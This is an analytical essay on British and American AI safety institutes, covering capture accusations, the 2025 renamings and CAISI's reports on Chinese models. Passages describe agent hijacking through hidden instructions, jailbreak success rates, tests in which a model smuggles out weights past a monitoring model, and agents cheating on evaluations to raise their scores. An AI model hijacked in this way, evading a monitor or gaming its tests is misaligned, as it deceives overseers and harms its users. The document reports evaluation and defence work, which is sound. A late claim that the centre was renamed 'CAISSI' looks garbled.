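That November, Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* gives his reasons. The Centre had research collaborations with UK AISI, was holding a conference with it in San Francisco, and belonged to US AISI's consortium of outside organisations. It also seemed to Cruz to have helped shape NIST AI 800-1, a document on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which cites the Centre several times.

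The claim about NIST AI 800-1 is more useful than a list of connections because it concerns something the institute produced. But the citations show only that the people who wrote the guidance had read the Centre's work. Cruz did not identify a recommendation that NIST would otherwise have left out, or a test result that the Centre had influenced. His description of the Centre also fits badly with the charge against Christiano. Cruz thought the Centre cared mainly about left-wing social policy, giving unemployment and inequality as examples, whereas other critics complain that safety advocates neglect those problems.

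Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, argued instead that the AI industry had captured US AISI. His main evidence, in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, was that technology companies had just asked Congress to establish the institute in law, which he called "classic regulatory capture". He also objected that Congress had neither created the institute nor funded it, and that the administration had taken $10 million from a fund for modernising government technology.

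Winfree called US AISI a regulator and expected companies to write their own rules, but the institute could not order a company to do anything, so there were no such rules. Congress had not authorised the institute. This weakness left it dependent on the president, who could rename or close it, but does not show that companies controlled it.

He also attacked the staff, citing Christiano's estimates and complaining of "cultural anthropologists" with little experience of technology. He presumably meant Adam Russell, the institute's chief vision officer, who had spent over a decade managing research programmes, some of them on AI, for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

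Some critics combine the two charges. According to Politico, researchers who dislike effective altruism suspect that its ties to the leading AI companies serve a commercial purpose. In their view, talk of catastrophe could bring in rules that hurt smaller competitors and distract officials from harm that AI already does. US AISI got past Anthropic's safeguards in most of its attempts and published the result, which is some evidence against this theory, since a captured tester would probably be lenient with the leading companies.

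### The British taskforce

In Britain, the first charge of capture came from critics focused on AI's present harms. In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens investigated the people around the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) describes a group "riddled with conflicts of interest" and under the combined influence of big technology companies and effective altruism.

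Christiano was on this list too, because he sat on the taskforce's advisory board before he joined US AISI. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's work, had received five grants worth a total of about $2.3 million from funders connected with effective altruism. Bengio's research institute in Montreal had taken $10 million from Google. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Clifford has since joined Anthropic, as openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* reported, though that is little evidence of how he acted in 2023.

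The Citizens did not identify a decision that any of these links had changed, but its question about what the government was doing to manage them was fair. DSIT did not reply when The Citizens asked what the department's conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

The Citizens also left out much of the board. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members in its first progress report, including three national-security officials and a practising family doctor. But the only two AI researchers, Bengio and Christiano, were both worried about catastrophe, so the board had no AI researcher to tell ministers that the danger was exaggerated.

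The staff and partner organisations had a similar slant, though not a uniform one. The taskforce hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety research groups, including the Center for AI Safety. Its partners included RAND and Christiano's testing project, but also a cybersecurity company and a nonprofit that would help it test for social harms. At least one of its recruits shared the critics' suspicion. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms. Two months later she welcomed the House committee's letter to NIST and told Politico that Congress was beginning to notice ideological views "wrapped up in scientific language".

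Hogarth, the chair, had invested in companies that his team might test. He agreed to measures that included selling personal holdings, according to a note to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments within the taskforce's scope, in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold three at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events. He kept his investment in Stability AI under an arrangement that denied him any personal gain. He also remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stand aside from its decisions on companies within the institute's scope.

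These terms are fairly strict and address most of the concern about Hogarth's finances, but not the concern about his opinions. In the spring of 2023 he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI", so optimists had reason to think that the chair had taken a side before he saw any test results. The government could balance his opinions only by appointing people who disagreed with him, and it had not done so on the AI research side of the board.

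The Citizens also accused the taskforce and the summit of favouring "a far-off apocalypse" over present harm. That was a harsh but accurate description of their priorities, but ministers had set them. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak himself was warning of catastrophic risks. His advisers may have persuaded him, or he may have picked advisers who already agreed with him, which would be ordinary politics. The published record of appointments does not show which happened.

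### Collin Burns and the suspicion after 2025

By mid-2025 neither institute had "safety" in its name, but suspicion of safety advocates persisted. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, published in September 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, a European group focused on AI's present harms, argued that effective altruism and longtermism received outsized resources because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions.

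In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and replaced him within days. News outlets disagree about whether he had started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall instead. The site had first written that Burns would leave CAISI, then corrected the story. Its *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the onboarding account in July. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said Burns was "reportedly pushed out after just four days on the job".

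The two accounts differ on whether the government removed a serving director or changed its mind about a candidate. They may be closer than they look, since a new official can still be completing paperwork after four days in the office. The government's reason is also uncertain. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

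Anthropic was in a serious dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Its leaders had also quarrelled in public with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, since October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. Yet the government was still dealing with the company. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported on 17 April, less than a week before the news about Burns, that the two sides were about to discuss that model.

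The White House may therefore have rejected Burns because it linked him to safety advocates, since his old employer, Anthropic, is the leading developer most closely associated with warnings about AI. Or it may have rejected him because it was fighting with Anthropic over a contract. In either case, if the Post's account is right, the White House judged a tester by where he had worked, much as Christiano's critics had done two years earlier.

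### How a tester's beliefs could affect a test

Most of this evidence concerns what people believed, who had paid them and where they had worked. Someone pessimistic about AI risk can still run a fair test. But beliefs can affect even an honest test, most easily by changing how hard the tester tries. A tester who expects a model to be dangerous may keep trying when it fails at a harmful task and stop once it succeeds.

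The American rule of allowing ten attempts per hacking challenge, for example, raises scores. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving the challenge at least once in ten. US AISI applied the rule to the reference models as well, so it did not single out the new model, though a tester who wanted to frighten people would like such a rule. It also published the number of successful attempts, so a sceptical reader can see how many results depended on one lucky attempt.

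The safety movement's influence is clearer in the British tests. Many of UK AISI's software and reasoning tasks came from METR, which grew out of Christiano's own project. The December results showed no sign that these tasks exaggerated the danger of new models, since o1 did not beat the best reference model in either area. Alarmists would also have been unlikely to publish the institutes' overall verdict on o1, although UK AISI's unpublished biology results weaken this argument.

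The institutes' choice of what to test is the strongest support for the charge of capture. The joint tests covered dangers that safety advocates worry about and left out the discrimination and privacy harms in DSIT's original plan. In the United States, safety advocates may have had influence even before the institute existed, because RAND helped write the order that set its priorities.

The national-security camp wanted most of the same tests as safety advocates. The Trump administration has little sympathy for effective altruists, yet the US centre still studies the same dangers. If only safety advocates had wanted those tests, the administration would probably have dropped them. Critics who focus on present harms can still reply that two powerful groups, rather than one, kept their concerns off the list.

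### The shortage of qualified people

Defenders of the early hiring can say that few people outside AI companies and safety nonprofits could have done the work. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT's only specialist in frontier AI had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years between them, and Hogarth described them as some of the hardest people in the world to hire. Few groups outside the companies had tested a frontier model before its release. One was Christiano's project, which had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

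A shortage of experts is a good explanation for the technical hires. It accounts for the same few organisations turning up repeatedly on staff lists, without any plan to take over the institutes. It is a weaker explanation for the advisory board, because people don't need to know how to test a model to say which harms deserve attention. The taskforce accepted this when it appointed a family doctor. The shortage also doesn't justify awarding a research grant without a competition. If RAND was the only group able to do the work, an open call would have shown that with little effort. The NIST scientists who reportedly objected to Christiano also had a scarce skill, in measurement, which the House committee thought AI safety research lacked.

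The shortage has also eased, at least in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so it can choose people with different views more freely than the taskforce could. The American body has struggled to keep even a director. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after about three months. If the Post is right, the White House had rejected Burns for having worked at one of the few places where people learn how frontier models behave.

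## What did the 2025 renamings change?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also gave the institute a criminal-misuse team to work with the Home Office, and promised closer ties with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. On 3 June Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI.

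Renaming a body may change only its label, or it may also change its scope (what the government wants it to examine) or its substance (what its staff actually do). Much of the argument in 2025 made no progress because ministers were talking about substance while their critics were talking about scope.

### Bias and freedom of speech

In the British press release, Kyle's department wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A few paragraphs later, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

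Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament two explanations that don't quite agree. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) described a division of labour in which bias was handled by other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further. He wrote that the new name reflected the priorities the staff "have always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

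The written statement is wrong about the institute's scope. In 2023, DSIT made societal impacts, including bias, one of four evaluation priorities. At the launch, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts.

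The statement is easier to defend on substance. The joint tests of Claude and o1 had not measured discrimination, so the promise Kyle withdrew had not yet affected the institute's best-known work.

The mention of freedom of speech is odder, because the 2023 priorities did not include it. The closest were disinformation campaigns and effects on democracy. Kyle may have had an American audience in mind. Senator Cruz had spent months warning that AI safety bodies would become censors, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. But Kyle gave Onwurah a different reason, that the change brought the institute into line with "public expectations". He cited no evidence of what the public expected.

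He also told her that he had instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The emphasis on origin was new. Open models, which anyone can download, had been in scope since 2023, and the institute had helped test Meta's Llama 3.1 the previous autumn. In the written statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously and then called for scrutiny of models from every country, presumably China above all.

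Both documents ended with a passage that pessimists would have wanted to see. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore such risks.

### How the British camps reacted

Critics concerned with present harms objected most. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He couldn't tell whether the government still had a plan for the harms that ministers had earlier assigned to the agency. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands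 and Britain, and thought ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared the largest internet platforms would decide what data goes into AI models.

Kyle's letter partly answers Birtwistle by naming the programmes that would take over, but the answer is weak. Under the 2023 plan, government staff would have tested the most advanced models for bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge is a competition that supports new solutions to bias, so it would be little help to someone who wanted to know how biased the newest models were.

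Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different complaint, about the new ties with defence. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of putting frontier models to military use, such as hackers extracting the sensitive data used to train them. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get those systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the British institute's new name had also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic.

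Among the optimists, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, thought the government had changed too little. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti argued that the new name achieved little because the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. She proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

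Bhatti therefore agreed with Kyle about the institute's past, although she disliked its work and he was defending it. Their agreement is decent evidence that the staff had never spent much time on bias. But it doesn't address Birtwistle's objection to the loss of a commitment.

### Layoffs and new wording in the United States

The American institute was in much more danger than the British one. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The order had given US AISI many of its duties, but rescinding it did not abolish the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure about two weeks later.

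On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that this might end US AISI because the cuts targeted people still on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were that new.

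The institute's defenders mostly talked about national security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would not make American companies any more competitive. None of the remarks Meyer quoted was about AI escaping human control. The defenders had judged that security was the better argument to put to this administration months before Lutnick dropped the word "safety".

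The institute survived the threat. Lutnick himself had seemed fairly friendly at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, where he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI and said he wanted the same light-touch standards for AI that had worked in cybersecurity.

The American institute's vocabulary changed first. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report, describes new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with US AISI. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, which helps people spot fakes, and asked the scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

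In Britain, Kyle removed bias from his institute's work, while the Trump administration kept the word but changed its meaning. A scientist who had looked for models that treat women or black people worse would now look for models with a political slant. But the administration could not fully remove the older meaning from NIST, because a 2020 law still directs the agency to support standards for detecting bias in AI training data, even if a press release or partner agreement leaves it out.

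### Lutnick's announcement

In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained that officials had long imposed "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by the government's national-security standards.

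Lutnick's charge does not fit US AISI well, since the institute had no power to regulate or censor anybody, and he gave no example. In an opinion piece the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) called the wording "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick would both free innovators from security standards and hold them to such standards. Perhaps the most natural reading is that Lutnick was criticizing Biden in the first half of the statement and describing the renamed institute's work in the second.

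Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks. It would develop guidelines and voluntary standards, and it would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks". Two more tasks were to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and to check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. A fifth was to coordinate testing with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services.

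The sixth, which has little to do with testing, is that CAISI would represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. A measurement laboratory can do that work, and NIST has long helped write international standards. But a foreign government reading a favourable CAISI report on an American model now knows that the same office has the job of opposing burdensome rules on that model.

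Many groups that wanted AI oversight were still relieved. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's response for ARI, treated the announcement as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". ARI had feared that the institute would disappear, so a new name was a minor loss by comparison. A month later, Carvao (2025) instead called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

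ARI could point to the second of the six tasks and Carvao to the sixth.

### The Action Plan and "back to basics"

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which gave CAISI far more to do. CAISI was to work with developers and other agencies, leading evaluations of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It was also to study the risks of using adversaries' AI in the American economy, and to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. Its other tasks included working on security standards for data centres, advising federal agencies on running their own evaluations, and recruiting leading AI researchers. By December, CAISI counted seventeen tasks assigned to it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan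 Priorities*.

The plan also recommended a research programme in the pessimists' own field, on interpretability and control, to be run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI's help. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and control means keeping a model in check even if it behaves badly. The plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and justified the research by military need, because a commander can't rely on a system nobody can predict. LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, welcomed the section, and so did ARI.

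In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Like Kyle with freedom of speech, the White House was dropping something that had barely featured. Eight months later, NIST still listed the revision as future work.

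The day after the plan appeared, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, seemed to contradict it. He told a technology trade association that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety, as FedScoop's *Kratsios* reported. He said the government had gone wrong by running "x-risk evals", tests for existential risk. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics", by which he meant measurement science and standards. Once NIST had defined a good evaluation, he said, companies could run as many as they liked.

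Kratsios exaggerated how much US AISI had done about existential risk. In its half of the joint tests, only the tasks on improving machine-learning models came close to the scenarios that worry pessimists, who fear that AI could speed up its own development. But he had a serious point about method. The joint tests had shown how hard it is to compare scores when a test's rules change, and an agreed standard would help.

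His proposal had a drawback that he did not discuss. If companies ran all the evaluations, they would again be judging their own systems, though by better standards. The plan published the day before had rejected that arrangement, at least for national security.

### The written remits compared

The table compares documents from 2023 and 2024 with documents from 2025. The British ones are DSIT's 2023 plan, Kyle's letter and statement, and the research agenda the institute published in May 2025. The American ones are NIST's 2024 descriptions of its testing work, Lutnick's six tasks, and the Action Plan.

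| Subject | UK AISI, 2023 | UK AISI, 2025 | US AISI, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and weapons | Part of one priority in four | Central, with a new team on crime | Included | Central |
| Loss of human control | One priority in four | Kept | "Safety risks" in general | Not among the six tasks; research on control in the Action Plan |
| Bias and social harms | One priority in four | Bias out; influence on people and wider social effects kept | Impacts on people and society | Not among the six tasks |
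| Foreign AI | No country singled out | All models, whatever their origin | Adversaries' misuse of American AI | Adversaries' own AI, including backdoors and propaganda |
| National advantage | Wider adoption of AI in Britain | Growth and public confidence in AI | American leadership in AI | Opposing burdensome foreign rules; dominance of standards |

The British columns differ mainly in the row on bias. The American columns differ in almost every row, especially the last two. In 2024, American officials worried that an adversary might misuse an American model. A year later, they also wanted to find flaws in the adversary's models and work out how to sell American ones.

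### What the British institute did next

On 11 March 2025, within a month of its renaming, the UK AI Security Institute advertised for researchers to join its control and alignment teams, in order to counter the loss of human control over AI. (Alignment is research on making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend.) The advertisement was the first evidence that the word "security" had not pushed out pessimists' concerns.

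The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May, according to the technology trade association techUK (2025). The agenda lists six kinds of risk. Three of them, hacking, dual-use science and crime, clearly suit the new name. The other three, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, were already in the 2023 plan in slightly different words.

The section on autonomous systems describes 50 tasks for judging whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The staff broke self-replication into the skills it requires and built tests for each. In one test, a model tries to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, and a second model watches for signs of theft. These tests address nearly the same risk as the 2023 plan, that models could deceive their operators and replicate.

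The alignment team was blunter in AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, posted the day after the agenda, writing that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Few pessimists would put it more strongly. That summer the institute opened a fund of more than £15 million for outside alignment research, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025). The fund pays for research on two problems, which AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes as stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

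The UK AI Security Institute has continued to work on loss of control and societal impacts since it was renamed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on each. By mid-2026 the institute listed alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, alongside hacking and safeguards.

The crime team was new, though the 2023 plan had mentioned cybercrime. The staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests many times, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. A high share of substantial answers would suggest that the developer had not trained the model well enough to refuse. The institute acknowledged that the tests used only text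 and one reply at a time, and that they measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would help a criminal more than a search engine would. It planned separate studies with human participants to test the latter.

The 2023 plan listed six societal impacts. Manipulation and persuasion clearly survived as "human influence", and psychological effects and effects on democracy could still fit under the newer headings. Bias and systemic discrimination did not survive, and privacy no longer has its own heading. Birtwistle was therefore right about bias, but Full Fact's broader fear about ethics was partly wrong, because a good deal of research on society continued.

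Hogarth, the institute's chair, claimed in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". Security had always been part of its work, and the 2023 plan put dangerous capabilities first among its priorities. But the plan covered both safety and security, and only one or two of its four priorities were about security in the ordinary sense. His claim is true only if "security" also covers AI systems that escape their operators' control, which is roughly how the institute has used the word since.

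Khlaaf's worry is harder to check. The research agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science, one area where the institute works with the defence laboratory, so outsiders can't tell from it whether scrutiny of military AI has been thorough. But the secrecy began before the renaming, since UK AISI had already withheld its biology results on Claude and o1 in 2024.

In Britain, the institute changed its name but only slightly changed its scope, dropping bias and taking on more ordinary crime. Its work hardly moved in the direction the new name suggested, and the largest visible growth was in alignment research, the subject most closely associated with "safety". The name would have misled both pessimists who lost faith in the institute because of it and optimists who thought ministers had stopped worrying about catastrophic risk.

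### American security testing before June 2025

In the United States, too, security work began before the name changed. On 20 November 2024, the day after the joint report on Claude, US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

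The members would share expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and jointly try to get advanced models to give dangerous help. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Several of these agencies also helped test o1, and the institutes published the results the following month.

The TRAINS taskforce is hard to reconcile with two opposite accounts of the renaming. Lutnick kept the taskforce, the institute's main national-security project, even though he implied that the Biden-era body had used national security as a cover for censorship. The institute was also already chairing the taskforce, which included the National Security Agency, while Biden was president, and this weakens any claim that Trump turned a civilian safety institute into an arm of the security services. Raimondo, who announced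 the taskforce, had called safe AI a matter of national security as well as public safety.

The taskforce continued under CAISI. NIST's March slides (2026) list the same main members as before, and by May it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### What changed in the American work

Testing for dangerous capabilities continued and probably grew. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements with companies also continued, but in altered form. In 2024 NIST had described the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as research on "capabilities and safety risks". By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National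 Security Testing*, which also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Kratsios got part of what he had asked for. CAISI drafted guidance on running reproducible automated evaluations, and published related work on statistics and on monitoring models after release. But its staff kept testing models while they wrote standards, and the March 2026 slides list leading the evaluation of American and foreign models as a goal.

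Research on agent hijacking shows how the same work can continue for a new purpose. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a file, and an AI agent reads and obeys them. US AISI published early experiments on this in January 2025, for which staff had built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. CAISI later added a system that improves its own attacks by keeping and varying those that work, and measured how much effort it took to hijack each model. Such a tool can help any company find weaknesses in its own agents. In the slides, CAISI also used it to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models were than American ones.

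A pessimist could find some encouragement in CAISI's research on cheating, which describes how AI agents try to raise their test scores without doing the task properly. When an agent cheats on an evaluation, every other result is harder to trust. This topic would also have suited an institute with "safety" in its name.

The bigger change is in the centre's purpose. The slides give CAISI five areas of focus: supporting the spread of AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, helping people use American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing whether an American model is dangerous fits under the fourth, but none is about protecting the public from AI. Britain's government has said since 2023 that it also wants AI to spread, but it has not asked its testers to shape foreign markets.

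Related bodies also dropped the word "safety" from their names. NIST now calls the international network of safety institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations, and existing members had to sign an amendment, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026). By then the consortium had about 280 members, though FedScoop found it unclear what they had been doing. Its topics still include "bias effects" in generative AI, alongside chemical and biological security.

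The two bodies still cooperate. They published a preliminary joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts this assessment as progress on the plan. According to the same audit, public records do not show whether federal agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

The American centre's scope changed much more than the British institute's, and its work changed too. Ittested American models for hacking and weapons risks under both administrations, so Lutnick's talk of censorship was mostly about the name. But its tasks stopped covering social harms and began to cover rival countries' models and the interests of American industry, and staff went on to test Chinese models. Lutnick's list of tasks mattered more than the new name. When the centre became CAISSI in 2026,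 NIST kept the six tasks almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI".

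## Are the American reports on Chinese models measurement or advocacy?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six evaluations of Chinese AI models, as the Action Plan required. These evaluations are the best test of whether the centre's newer duties bias its results. CAISI's duty to promote American AI gives it a motive to find fault with Chinese rivals, but it disclosed enough about its methods for outsiders to look for signs of bias.

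| Published | Chinese model | Main American reference models | Subjects | CAISI's verdict on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, security, Party narratives, adoption | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| 12 Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, Party narratives, adoption | Best Chinese model so far, behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software |
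| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost | About 8 months behind |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Capability, security, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Recent frontier models | Hacking | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

The sixth evaluation, in September 2026, covered the hacking skills of GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai makes the GLM models. All are open-weight (downloadable), so CAISI did not need the developers' cooperation to test them.

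### DeepSeek and the secretary

The first evaluation was the most disputed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built privately with universities and other agencies. CAISI ran the downloaded weights rather than using DeepSeek's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

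DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, and GPT-5 solved 74%. GPT-5-mini, a smaller American model, performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and some of them sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.

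In the press release, Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The technical report was more cautious. In a disclaimer quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". It also called its findings preliminary and acknowledged known limitations in its measurements.

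CAISI's scores support part of what Lutnick said. Its December report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores for all the main models on eight capability benchmarks, and at least one American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on each. The gap was over 33 percentage points on Cybench but barely one on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks. A company choosing a model to run on its own computers could not have chosen GPT-5 or Opus 4, and V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six.

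NIST also overstated the cost finding. Its heading was that DeepSeek cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the figure beneath it covered only GPT-5-mini, which cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported this correctly. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, which understates the difference. If V3.1 costs a dollar, GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents, so V3.1 costs 54% more.

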